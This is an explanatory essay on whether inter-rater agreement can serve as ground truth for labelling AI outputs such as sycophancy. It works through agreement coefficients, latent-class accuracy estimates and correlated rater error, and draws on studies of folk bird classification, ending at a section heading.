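# Inter-rater agreement as a ground truth for labelling AI outputs

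## What agreement between raters can and cannot show

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same items, called raters, give them the same labels. Psychologists, physicians and content analysts have measured it for decades. Developers of AI systems now depend on it too, because many of the labels they want to put on an AI's output, such as "harmful", "sycophantic" or "well written", cannot be checked against an instrument or answer key. To score another rater or a machine, researchers compare its labels with a reference label that they treat as correct, which machine-learning researchers usually call ground truth. When no instrument or answer key exists, the only basis for the reference label is often that several raters chose it.

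Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is about to leave her job to sell handmade candles, has enough savings for four months, and would like its opinion. The chatbot replies with three warm paragraphs about courage and talent, and suggests keeping some money aside in the last sentence. Two raters must mark the answer as sycophantic or not, where sycophancy means flattery at the expense of what the user needed to hear. One rater marks it sycophantic because four months of savings is very little and the warning is weak and comes last. The other marks it not sycophantic because the answer does include the warning, and someone describing a decision she has already made deserves some tact.

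Neither rater has misread the answer, and at first it is hard to see what could prove either of them wrong. If the chatbot had given her the wrong tax rate, somebody could look the rate up. That would be an external check, meaning evidence about the right label that does not come from the raters' judgement, such as a biopsy used to check a doctor's reading of a scan. There is no similar reference for flattery. If the candle business fails, the failure shows that the plan was risky, which both raters already knew. A written definition from the developer helps less than one might hope, because the raters still have to judge whether the answer fits it, and they may disagree about that too. A third rater adds one more judgement of the same kind. The remaining option is to have several people label many answers and measure how often their labels match.

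### The case for agreement

Agreement is unforced when raters reach the same label through their own separate judgments, without discussion, influence from a senior colleague, sight of another rater's answer, or a rule that dictates the result. According to an old argument, unforced agreement is about as close to objectivity as anyone gets.

The English physicist Norman Campbell made a bold version of the argument in *What Is Science?* (1921). To avoid presupposing an external world, he defined science as "the study of those judgments concerning which universal agreement can be obtained." His reasoning starts from ordinary life. Someone wakes up convinced of having heard a bang at the front door. If another person in the room heard it too, there was a noise. If the other person shows no sign of having heard anything, it was a dream. The two experiences may feel exactly alike, and the sleeper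 needs other people to tell them apart. Campbell thought that belief in an external world comes from this test, and that science applies it much more strictly than common sense does.

He answered the objection that scientists quarrel all the time by saying that they quarrel about conclusions, while people generally agree on the underlying judgements, such as that one event came before another. He granted that a perverse person could deny seeing what everyone else sees, but argued that the person's behaviour would show otherwise. For example, a man who claims not to see a table but walks round it shows that he does see it.

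Colour blindness is the objection most relevant to labelling. Colour-blind people are honest and consistent, and attempts to trap them in a contradiction fail, yet some of them call a pink object and a greenish-blue one the same colour. Agreement is therefore not universal, and Campbell accepted the consequence that colour, judged by eye, is no part of the subject-matter of science. A second test can still distinguish the objects. Through a red glass, everyone, including colour-blind people, sees the pink objects as a lighter shade than the greenish ones, which divides the objects exactly as most people had divided them without the glass. This test is evidence that the majority had been right about the colours, which their numbers alone could not have settled.

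It helps to ask whether a label can be checked against evidence other than raters' judgments. Sycophancy may be such a label. A tester could present the candle plan to the chatbot again, this time as the idea of someone the user dislikes, and see whether the praise disappears. This tests the system's habits better than it tests the one answer, but the evidence doesn't depend on the raters. It is hard to imagine a similar check for "well written".

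John Ziman, also a physicist, saw agreement as the product of a social process. Scientists must first accept that "a consensus is possible and desirable" on a given problem (quoted in Nerlich, 2013), and Ziman called such problems consensible. In *Reliable Knowledge* (1978) he traced scientific observation back to perception. Observers can compare what they see because they share an ability to recognise patterns, which they can use without being able to write down its rules. A classification made this way, from the look of the whole, is a pattern judgement and is closely related to what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. *Pattern recognition* (2013), a post by the philosopher John Wilkins on the blog Evolving Thoughts, treats it as a third activity beside induction and deduction. The post cites the ornithologist Ernst Mayr, who took his agreement with New Guinea hunters about birds as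 a sign that the species were real.

If Ziman is right, the two raters of the candle answer can agree without first stating a rule, and their agreement can still count as an observation. They need only have the same capacity and apply it to the same thing. But Ziman did not think every part of science was equally dependable. According to a summary by the bookseller Powell's, he compared science to a map of a country that nobody can visit, and such a map can be wrong even where all the mapmakers agree.

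The phrase "unforced agreement" comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who went further than either physicist. In *Science as solidarity*, an essay from the 1980s that was put online in 2012, Rorty (2012) starts with the habit of tying science to objectivity and objectivity to correspondence with reality. He proposed dropping the second link. He argued that objectivity is simply unforced agreement, and that science deserves admiration for its institutions, which bring people to agree by persuasion instead of force.

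Labelling differs from Rorty's laboratory in two ways. First, Rorty's scientists talk to one another, and he treats free discussion as the model of unforced agreement. Raters who label separately don't talk, because once one rater has persuaded another, their two labels are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Second, someone running a labelling project might worry about mistakes that all the raters share, such as five raters all being swayed by a confident tone. A view on which agreement is all there is to being right leaves little room for such mistakes. Rorty would reply that calling the five mistaken means expecting better-informed people to come to disagree with them. That reply is fair, but it means that the five raters' agreement can't establish that a label is right until we know something about the raters.

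### Knowing and merely agreeing

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher of science Boaz Miller asks when an outsider who cannot check a view independently may infer that it is true from a community's agreement on it. He answers that the inference holds when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Showing this mostly means ruling out rival explanations. One is luck, as when somebody reads the right time off a stopped watch. Another is what he calls epistemic misfortune, in which a shared bias or misleading evidence keeps people wrong however carefully they think. A third is that people agreed for reasons unconnected with truth. For example, in 1956 American geneticists issued a joint report on radiation that hid their disagreements about safe exposure, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

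Miller sets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The parties must share standards of evidence and basic assumptions about what there is to describe (social calibration). Their view must rest on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree (apparent consilience). The parties must also be varied (social diversity).

A second person's agreement supports a view only so far as that person was more likely to agree if the view was true than if it was false, so reaching the view separately is not enough. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Miller discusses, imagines a thousand followers who blindly repeat a guru's opinion and so add no support to it. Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, extended this to groups. He argued that a consensus points to knowledge if nobody coerced it, the group is large, and its members share no other property that could explain the agreement.

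Miller cites stomach ulcers as a counterexample to Tucker. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with bacteria and helped to show that they were the cause. Several influences with different sources, rather than a single bias, sustained the mistaken view. An influential paper of 1954 seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, and its author far outranked the theory's defenders. Accepted physiology made it implausible that bacteria could live in stomach acid. Drug companies earned more from antacids taken for life than they could from one course of antibiotics. Three raters can similarly agree on a chatbot's answer for different reasons that have little to do with its content. If one likes long answers, another likes tidy lists and the third likes a confident tone, all three will rate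 an answer with those features "high quality".

Evidence can look varied and still come from one source. In an imaginary case used to argue for diversity of evidence, several kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless and share no flawed assumption, but tobacco companies funded every one. A labelling team has a similar problem if a single contractor recruited all the raters, trained them together and dismisses those who often differ from the majority. Even if they work in separate rooms, each rater has a reason to guess what the others will say.

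Miller accepts the sociologist Steve Fuller's claim that an "accidental" consensus, in which each person reaches the view alone and for private reasons, cannot amount to knowledge. Fuller's standard example is an opinion poll, where no one checks that respondents understood the question in the same way and a change of wording can change the result. This is a problem for anyone who relies on separate raters, who are quite like poll respondents. The usual remedy is a codebook, the written definitions, rules and examples that project leaders tell raters to apply. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, contrasts the bare instruction "high quality", which leaves each rater to decide the standard, with a rule that passes an answer if it shows every requested behaviour, breaks no stated constraint and makes no factual claim that the supplied record fails to support. The rule gives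 raters something to compare. If a codebook is too prescriptive, however, it determines the label, and agreement shows only that people can follow instructions. For example, if a codebook defined sycophancy as "more than two compliments", raters would show excellent agreement about the candle answer because they would only have to count the compliments.

Discussion between raters poses a related problem, because only the labels they gave beforehand are evidence of unforced agreement. Yet Miller objects to Goldman that people who criticise one another's reasoning often end up with better views than they would have reached alone, and this is probably true of raters too. Many projects compromise by having raters label separately and discuss their disagreements afterwards. This second step is called adjudication, and it can also be done by a further rater. Jarmak advises keeping every rater's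 original label beside the adjudicated one, because adjudication can settle an item while leaving the category ambiguous.

### Kappa, alpha and the adjectives

Counting how often two raters match is a misleading way to measure agreement. Jarmak points out that two raters who pass everything agree on every item but are useless. She also works through a less extreme case, in which two raters mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Each passes 90, including five that the other fails. They therefore differ on ten answers, and their observed agreement is 0.90.

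Now imagine that neither had read anything, and that each had scattered 90 passes and 10 fails at random. Both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes an expected agreement of 0.82. The real raters beat that by 0.08, when the most they could have beaten it by was 0.18. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the ratio of the two:

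κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that. For the graders who pass everything, expected agreement is already 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and kappa does not exist. If instead each rater passes half of the answers, with the same ten disagreements, kappa is far higher:

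| | Each passes 90 of 100 | Each passes 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Only one passes | 10 | 10 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

This sensitivity is sometimes a defect, but it is useful when a project's purpose is to find bad answers. In the first column, at least one rater failed 15 answers, and both raters failed only 5 of those. In the second column, at least one rater failed 55, and both failed 45. The first pair agreed much less about which answers were bad, a difference that isn't visible in the agreement figure of 0.90.

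Researchers must choose how to correct for chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language research, lists several that define chance differently. The S coefficient of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein assumes all categories are equally likely, and gives the first pair of raters 0.80. Gwet's AC1, designed to stay stable when one label dominates, gives them about 0.88. The same hundred pairs of labels gave a kappa of 0.44. Jarmak notes that reporting kappa without the label frequencies leaves out the quantities that determined it.

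Cohen's kappa fits two raters who both labelled everything. Real projects tend to have a changing pool of raters, items that some of them skipped, and scales that run from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha handles all of this by counting disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected term is the disagreement that would arise if all the labels were shuffled randomly among the items. Because alpha compares pairs of labels within an item, it can be used with any number of raters and with missing labels. The analyst also chooses how to measure the distance between labels. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1 and one between 1 and 5 counts as 16, whereas plain kappa would count each as one mismatch.

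When there are two raters and no gaps, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not equivalent to it, contrary to James's description, because alpha pools the two raters' label frequencies and kappa keeps them separate. The difference appears when one rater is stricter. Suppose the first rater passes 70 of 100 answers and the second passes only 40, all of them among those 70. They agree on 70 answers. Kappa is 0.44 and alpha is 0.40, because alpha counts the difference in strictness as disagreement, while kappa's expected-agreement term partly discounts it. Neither treatment is wrong, but the harsher one seems more apt for a reference label, because a label that depends on which rater was on duty is a poor standard.

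Authors often describe a coefficient with an adjective, usually one from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. Landis and Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect", but admitted that the cutoffs were arbitrary. James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted, and Jarmak notes that no threshold guarantees that the labels are true. Sampling error alone can move a result across several bands. For the first pair of raters above, with 100 answers, the usual 95% interval around 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". James wants every report to include such intervals, and cites work by Klie and colleagues, who found that many papers on language datasets give kappa-type figures without accounting for lopsided labels, sample size or the raters' expertise.

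### From agreement to accuracy

All these coefficients measure reliability, which is how far repeated or separate judgements of the same item give the same label. People who use the label usually care about validity, which is how far the label captures what they want it to. To see what reliability can show about validity, we can assume for now that every answer has a right label, pass or fail, though this is already a bold assumption for the candle answer.

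If two raters each give the correct binary label 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given the true label, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of answers, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two raters who are each wrong 80% of the time also agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether raters are accurate or have mostly reversed the labels, which could happen if a team misread its codebook. It also doesn't show whether the raters are equally accurate, since a rater who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time also agree on 68%.

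Kappa does not help here, and it also varies with the proportion of answers that deserve a pass. The two 80% raters have a kappa of 0.36 when half of all answers deserve a pass, but only about 0.17 when 90% do, even though their accuracy is unchanged.

Raters can also produce good labels when their agreement is low. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time on a balanced batch, the kappa between any two of them is only 0.36, but their majority vote is right on 94% of answers. James cites work by Wong and Paritosh on this difference between the reliability of one rater and that of a combined label. A project that drops a category because pairs of raters reach only 0.36 may be dropping one that a majority vote would have labelled well, provided that the raters' errors really are independent.

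A third rater changes what one can infer. Write each rater's accuracy as *a*, and define the rater's edge over guessing as *c* = 2*a* − 1, so that a coin-tosser has an edge of 0 and a perfect rater an edge of 1. If errors are independent, and each rater is equally accurate on passes and on fails, then for any two raters

2 × agreement − 1 = *c*₁ × *c*₂

If the first and second raters agree on 0.74 of the answers, the first and third on 0.66, and the second and third on 0.62, the products of each pair's edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first rater's edge, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The first rater's edge is therefore 0.8, and dividing the first two products by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the others. These edges correspond to accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, calculated without an answer key.

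Edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 produce exactly the same agreements as the positive edges, so we have to assume that the raters do better than chance. The estimates are also sensitive to sampling error. With 100 answers, the agreement of 0.62 could easily come out as 0.57, and the calculation would then return an accuracy above 100% for the first rater.

The general method dates from 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It can handle more than two labels and raters who favour one label, such as someone who catches nearly every harmful answer but also flags many harmless ones. The procedure starts with a rough guess at each item's true label, often the majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater gives each label to items of each true class. It then re-estimates the items' labels,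 giving more weight to raters who seem to err less, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The weights can matter a good deal. If the 0.8 and 0.7 raters above pass an answer and the 0.9 rater fails it, a majority vote records a pass without any sign of doubt. Given the estimated accuracies, and assuming passes and fails are equally common, that pass has about a 51% chance of being right.

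The "true label" here is the hidden classification that best explains which raters agreed with each other. The calculation doesn't show that this classification corresponds to sycophancy, harm, or whatever else the project was meant to label.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Everything in the last few paragraphs depends on independent errors, and raters who never speak to one another can still fail to have them. Correlated error is error that raters share because they have the same training, cues, biases or information. A standard formula gives its cost. If *n* raters give scores whose errors are equally large and have the correlation *r* between any two raters, their average is only as precise as the average of

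*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent raters. For five raters and a correlation of 0.5 this comes to 5 / 3, or about 1.7. Adding raters barely helps: however many join, the equivalent number never reaches 2. The formula is exact for averages of scores and only a guide for yes/no votes, but the direction is the same.

Raters' errors can be correlated simply because some items are harder than others. Suppose that every rater is certain to be right on half the answers, and that each is right 60% of the time, independently, on the other half. Each rater's overall accuracy is 80%, but all the mistakes fall on the same half of the batch. This gives a correlation of 0.25 between the raters' errors, so five raters are worth as much as 2.5 independent ones. Two raters agree on 76% of answers, instead of the 68% expected if their errors were independent across the whole batch. Someone who assumed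 such independence and worked backwards from 76% would estimate each rater's accuracy at 86%.

Jarmak raises the same concern about panels of language models, which may share training data, prompts and examples. Four models can repeat a software command that does not exist and outvote the one that is right. This risk is one thing to check before approving an AI judge, a language model that labels the outputs of AI systems. Human raters share schooling, a codebook and often an employer. The kind of diversity Miller asks for should lower the correlation between raters' errors, but how much has to be measured. Jarmak says the same about mixing models from different families.

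Shared error does the most damage when raters rely on the same cue. Suppose three raters mark answers as correct or incorrect according to how confident they sound, and this cue matches actual correctness for 60% of answers. Each rater independently follows the cue on a random 90% of answers and gives the opposite mark on the rest. Any two raters then agree on 82% of answers, and if half the answers sound confident, their kappa is 0.64, which is labelled "substantial". From three pairwise agreements of 0.82, the three-rater calculation gives an accuracy of 0.9 for each rater. Their actual accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, not much better than chance.

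The 0.9 correctly measures how closely each rater follows the cue. Adding raters who rely on the same cue would only make this estimate more precise, and the Dawid and Skene procedure would converge on the same wrong classification. Looking up just fifty of the answers would expose the problem, because about 21 of each rater's labels would be wrong, compared with the five that the calculation implied.

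## Bird names in New Guinea and the Amazon

The ornithologist Ernst Mayr liked to tell how closely New Guinea hunters agreed with him about birds. As a young man he spent several months collecting birds in the Arfak Mountains among people he called superb woodsmen. In a 1963 version of the story, he reported that they had 136 names for the area's 137 bird species and confused only two species. He did not believe this was coincidence, and concluded that hunters and museum taxonomists were dealing with "the same non-arbitrary discontinuities of nature". The philosopher Ludwig traces how a generation of anthropologists built on such remarks in *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*.

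Mayr used the hunters as evidence in a dispute with other biologists. In 1949 a critic named Burma had argued that lines of descent are continuous, so any division of them is arbitrary and a species is only a mental construct. Mayr answered that the gaps between populations living in the same place are striking, whatever happened over millions of years. The hunters were good evidence for this because they saw the same gaps without having heard of the dispute. But their testimony supported only a fairly narrow claim, about birds that live side by side at one time.

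### The hunters and their guns

Mayr and the hunters were very unlikely to have copied each other, since the hunters had not learned their names from a museum catalogue and Mayr already knew the Latin ones. But the two sides did not choose the specimens independently. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Mayr explained that he gave the hunters three small guns. When one of them brought in a rare bird, he asked for more of it by its local name, so that they would not come back with common ones. The 137 species were the ones he had collected by the end. A drab bird that the hunters had not named, or that they mistook for a common one, was therefore less likely to reach the collection and count against them. It is now impossible to tell how much difference this made.

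Two people can also sort the same birds into nearly the same number of groups but group them differently, so the closeness of 136 to 137 is weak evidence of agreement by itself. The argument depends on Mayr's further claim that every name but one referred to a single species. He made that comparison himself and treated the hunters as one rater, so it doesn't show how often two hunters would have given the same bird different names.

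The exception was a pair of small green warblers that shared a name. Mayr told the Academy he was sure that the right old man would have known another name for one of them. He may have been right, but if every match is evidence for species and every mismatch only shows that the researcher asked the wrong man, no result could have counted against the theory. The retelling on Evolving Thoughts adds that Western ornithologists also disagreed about the exception.

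Jared Diamond repeated the exercise with the Fore, another New Guinea people, in a study published in 1966. He too found a one-to-one correspondence between local and scientific names for birds, which he wrote "strikingly illustrates the objective reality of the species". Finding the same match in a second people makes luck a poor explanation, but Diamond changed only one side of the comparison, and the standard was again a list drawn up by Western ornithologists.

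### Sorting skins on a table

The anthropologist Brent Berlin studied how different peoples classify plants and animals, a field known as ethnobiology. While working among the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, he received a dissertation on plant names among the Hanunóo of the Philippines. The two systems looked so alike that he joked about having discovered ancient contact across the Pacific. Two raters can agree because one copied the other, but in this case copying was wildly implausible. Berlin concluded that both peoples had recognised the same structure in nature.

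Berlin demonstrated the same idea in the classroom. He tipped a basket of museum skins from several brightly coloured Amazonian species onto a table and asked a student volunteer to sort them. By his account, the student always made neat stacks that perfectly matched the species recognised by ornithologists and by the Aguaruna and Huambisa, the Peruvian peoples whose land the birds came from. The student had no names for the birds and had never hunted them, so neither language nor long experience could explain the stacks. However, brightly coloured birds are an easy test, and Mayr's green warblers would have been harder to sort.

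In *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, the anthropologist Boster describes three later, more careful studies that he and his colleagues made with Amazonian bird specimens. They began with a fact that Mayr's story leaves out, that people who share a language often disagree about what a bird is called. In the first study, from 1986, Boster, Berlin and O'Neill asked Aguaruna and Huambisa people to name each specimen. For every pair of specimens, they calculated how far the names overlapped, from 0 if no one ever gave both the same name to 1 if people named the two identically. They compared this overlap with the distance between the birds in the scientific classification, and found that people tended to confuse birds that ornithologists consider close relatives. An agreement coefficient would have subtracted these disagreements, even though their pattern matched the scientific classification.

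For the second study, in 1987, Boster recruited American undergraduates who had no training in zoology and did not know South American birds. Each sorted 15 songbirds and 15 birds from other orders, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers. They used a successive pile sort, which produces a complete branching tree of the birds' similarities. Boster chose the two sets so that their scientific trees had the same shape. The students, the Aguaruna, the Huambisa and the scientists agreed "to a considerable extent", and in both studies agreement was closer on the other orders than on the songbirds. Boster's explanation is that songbirds diversified most recently, so the differences between them are less clear. If he is right, agreement was lower on the songbirds because they were harder to tell apart, even though the sorters' skill was the same.

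Neither study could show which features people were looking at. The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade saw that this mattered because people can agree for different reasons. Suppose three people look at a gull, a jay and a cardinal, and all say the gull is the odd one out. One may have noticed its webbed feet, another its long beak and the third its lack of a crest. They agree because those features go together in nature, so their agreement reveals little about how people see.

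In 1989 Boster and D'Andrade tested for this by reversing the method of numerical taxonomy, in which biologists measure many features of each specimen and compute a classification from them. Boster and D'Andrade started from the existing classifications by Aguaruna, Huambisa, students and scientists, and used 16 measurements of size and colour to work out how much weight each group had given to each feature. This method is useful for pattern judgements because nobody has to explain what they see. All the groups had relied on the same features for the songbirds, and all had switched to the same new set of features for the other orders.

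This result is mixed evidence that agreement reflects real species. If the groups had used different features and still agreed, as in the gull example, the classification would have had several separate supports. Instead they used the same cues, which can produce correlated errors. However, they changed cues when the birds changed, which they would not have done if they had simply had a fixed prejudice about colour, for example. Raters who judge answers by a confident tone, by contrast, do so whatever the answer is about. Boster and D'Andrade took the change in cues to mean that people pick whichever features give the most informative classification of the specimens in front of them.

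### What counts as a match

Berlin had not always believed that people everywhere see the same species. In 1966 he published a study of Tzeltal plant names with the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven, and it came to the opposite conclusion. They took 200 Tzeltal categories that speakers did not divide any further and compared each with botanical species:

| Tzeltal category | Share of 200 | Number |
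|---|---|---|
| Broader than one species | 41% | 82 |
| Matches one species | 34% | 68 |
| Narrower than one species | 25% | 50 |

They wrote that the categories "clearly do not correspond in any predictable way with botanical species". Usefulness seemed to explain the pattern better. The Tzeltal made fine distinctions among crops and other useful plants and lumped together plants they had little use for. Even the 34% was weak evidence of independent agreement, because many of those plants had been introduced and the team thought most of the matches reflected contact with Hispanic culture.

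Seven years later the same three researchers reversed themselves on essentially the same data. They had changed the unit of comparison. In English, "sweet corn", "popcorn" and "dent corn" all name plants of a single species, *Zea mays*. If the unit is any category with no subdivisions, there are three categories narrower than a species and no matches, but if the unit is the plain name "corn", there is one match. The 1973 paper used the second rule and called such categories folk generics.

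Suppose, for illustration, that the 50 narrow categories were varieties of 20 plants, each a single species. Counting those plants instead leaves 170 categories, of which 88 match a species. The match rate rises from 34% to 52%, though no Tzeltal speaker has changed an answer. The 82 broad categories still wouldn't count as matches unless a group of related species were accepted as a match too.

The team had reasons to choose folk generics as the new unit. They are the names that children learn first and adults use most, and the team argued that languages in general have them. Focusing on them also let researchers compare different peoples' systems. But identifying them took complicated rules, which can give wrong results. The rules depend partly on the form of the name, so "white pine" counts as a kind of "pine" because it contains the word. "Hound", "setter" and "terrier" do not contain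 the word "dog", so, as Boster points out, the rules put "dog" at the same level as "tree" and "bird".

The reversal is a problem for anyone who quotes a single figure for agreement. Both units are defensible and measure different things, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose the one that supports the conclusion they want. A team labelling chatbot answers has the same freedom if it can report agreement on either the single label "sycophantic" or five subtypes of sycophancy.

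### Shared eyes or a shared world

The most serious objection to Berlin came from Scott Atran, a cognitive anthropologist who accepted that people agree. He argued from 1981 onwards that cultures produce similar groupings because human minds process similar material in the same way. His best evidence was a set of categories that recur in many cultures but match nothing in scientific taxonomy, such as "tree", "bug", "hawk" and "sparrow". People all over the world would agree about which plants are trees, but a biologist would still say that they had not identified a natural group, because trees do not form a single branch of the plant kingdom.

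Boster replies that the contrast between shared perception and real differences is false, because human perception evolved by natural selection to make sense of living things. Shared perception would then be the means by which people detect real differences. This is surely partly right, since an animal that could not tell a hawk from a pigeon would not have lived long. But selection favours judgements that are useful enough, and Evolving Thoughts points out that this guarantees only a workable balance between false alarms and misses. "Tree", for example, is a very useful category even though trees are not a single evolutionary group.

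Ludwig defends realism differently, by giving up Berlin's view that one classification is more natural than all the others. Living things differ in their anatomy, behaviour, ecology, genes and ancestry, and these differences do not always divide them into the same groups. Biologists disagree about which to use. In 2011, Groves and Grubb doubled the number of species in the cattle and antelope family by applying a species concept based on ancestry. Ludwig thinks two classifications can both be accurate while tracking different things. Where all the differences mark out the same group, as with jaguars, people will agree whatever their interests. The argument from agreement therefore works well for jaguars but poorly for trees.

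That position is sensible, but it makes agreement less informative than Mayr had hoped. If we know only that two peoples agree about a category, we can't tell whether it is like "jaguar" or like "tree". We have to examine the genes or the ancestry to find out, and after that the agreement adds little.

Atran also saw that scientists' classifications might not be independent of everyone else's. In 1993 he suggested that if folk categories fitted the classical taxonomy better than one based on descent, the reason might be that common sense still influenced science. Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, made this comparison for three unrelated languages (Anindilyakwa from northern Australia, Tlingit from Alaska and Zapotec from Mexico). They used folk generics, which are categories at the level of "duck" or "pigeon"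 in English. Their source for the classical Linnaean taxonomy was the 1974 edition of a standard checklist of the world's birds, which relied mainly on visible anatomy and behaviour. They also used the 2023 edition, which was influenced by modern work on ancestry, and a set of evolutionary trees.

Wilson and Kemp first counted the folk categories that coincided exactly with some grouping in the checklist, whether a species, a genus or something larger. In each language at least 70% did, and the counts were nearly the same with either edition. Anindilyakwa had 55 matches among 77 categories with both editions, Tlingit had 76 of 86 with the old edition and 74 with the new, and Zapotec had 51 of 68 with the old and 52 with the new. Wilson and Kemp accept that these differences are too small to mean anything.

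They then tested how well one can predict whether two birds share a name. For every pair of species, they measured the distance between the two birds in each checklist and in the evolutionary trees. They also estimated roughly how alike the birds look from eleven body measurements, such as mass, beak length and tail length. The table gives the Bayesian information criterion for each prediction. Lower scores are better, and each extra predictor adds a penalty.

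| Distance used to predict a shared name | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| Evolutionary trees | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

The 1974 checklist was the best single predictor of which birds share a name in all three languages, although it is the least accurate of the three scientific accounts of how birds are related. Eleven body measurements, with no information about colour or song, predicted shared names better than the evolutionary trees did, and adding them to the checklist improved its predictions. For example, one Anindilyakwa name covers two kites, an eagle and a falcon. The checklist puts the little eagle and the whistling kite in different families, and the model estimated a 39%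 chance that they share a name when it used the checklist alone. Adding the body measurements raised the estimate to 66%.

Wilson and Kemp conclude that people and Linnaean taxonomists agreed partly because they saw birds in the same way, and that agreement has declined as biologists have turned to evidence that isn't visible. The gap between the old checklist and the evolutionary trees is large enough to support this. The gap between the two editions is less convincing, at least for Zapotec, where it is only about 11 points. Wilson and Kemp treat anything above 10 as strong evidence, but each of the 152 Zapotec birds appears in 151 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

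Their result changes the ornithologist's role in Mayr's story. Mayr used the museum's list of species as the reference label for scoring the hunters. If people made that list by looking at birds, however expertly, they were additional raters with the same visual system as the hunters. An external check would need other evidence, such as genes. Shared eyesight does not fully explain the agreement, though, because most folk categories still match a grouping in the 2023 checklist. Mayr's claim was also about species living in one place, while the pairs mostly test larger groups, where resemblance is more likely to mislead.

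Outside evidence has occasionally favoured the local raters over the scientists. Wilson and Kemp mention that the Iban of Borneo had long distinguished two kinds of marang tree, which botanists treated as one until a recent genetic study. In Peru, the Aguaruna had a name, *inchítuch*, for a bird that ornithologists had not yet described. Work on the first Aguaruna dictionary helped bring the bird, now called the orange-throated tanager, to ornithologists' attention.

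### Birds, ants and hummingbirds

The entomologist E. O. Wilson tried Mayr's experiment with ants. Evolving Thoughts reports that he could count several dozen species, while the local people offered something like "the black ones, the bitey ones and the red ones". The anecdote is second-hand and probably polished, but the explanation given is plausible. Mayr's hunters depended on birds for their living, whereas the people Wilson asked did not depend on ants. Web of Stories' *The natives*, an oral history recorded in 1997, has Mayr linking the hunters' knowledge to their diet. He said they had no domestic animals and got their protein from birds they shot, apart from some wild pig.

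If attention matters this much, people should know some birds much better than others. *What's in a Bird's Name?* (Arcilla, Salazar Samecash and colleagues, 2025) reports how many birds have names among the Aguaruna, one of the two peoples in Berlin's classroom story. Between 2004 and 2020, the researchers surveyed birds with residents of ten communities and asked the most knowledgeable people for names. Of the 427 species surveyed, 38% had a name of their own, whereas earlier work had suggested that 80 to 90% of animal species did. Another 31% shared a name with other species, and 31% had no known name.

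As one would expect, conspicuous and useful birds were more likely to have their own names. Parrots, which are loud and colourful, had individual names in 88% of cases, and guans and curassows, which are large and good to eat, in 75%. No puffbird had one, perhaps because puffbirds sit still for long periods and people seldom see them. Only 17% of hummingbirds had their own name, although they appear in many Aguaruna stories and so people have a reason to care about them. Hummingbirds are tiny and fast, which makes them hard to see properly even for people who care about them.

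Part of the gap between 38% and the earlier figures may come from how researchers chose the birds. Earlier studies used specimens obtained locally or lists that people gave from memory. A bird that nobody notices is unlikely to appear in either, which is the same problem as with Mayr's guns. Arcilla and colleagues worked from field surveys, so they included birds that people overlook. But their figure may be too low, because this knowledge is declining and some names may be known only to a few people they did not meet.

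Boster's undergraduates had no reason to care about Amazonian birds, but they sorted them much as the Aguaruna did when they had the skins in front of them and an experimenter asking them to compare. This only seems to contradict the findings above, because a sorting task measures which differences people can see when asked to look, while the names they give depend on which differences they have had cause to notice in ordinary life. Wilson's informants might have done far better with pinned ants and a magnifying glass.

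## Specialists identifying plankton and fossil shells

Mayr's hunters and Boster's students had no training in taxonomy, whereas professional taxonomists often spend years on one small group of organisms. In the 1990s, the El Kef blind test gave an early reason to doubt that this experience ensures close agreement. Geologists were arguing over whether planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with chalky shells, had died out suddenly or gradually at the end of the Cretaceous. Four experienced researchers with opposing views received the same six rock samples, without knowing which came from before the extinction. Each counted between 45 and 59 species in the Cretaceous samples, but only 16 names appeared on all four lists.

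Each researcher had prepared the rock in their own way and picked out different shells. It was therefore impossible to tell how much of their seemingly severe disagreement came from giving the same shells different names and how much from looking at different shells.

### Six hundred shells, glued down

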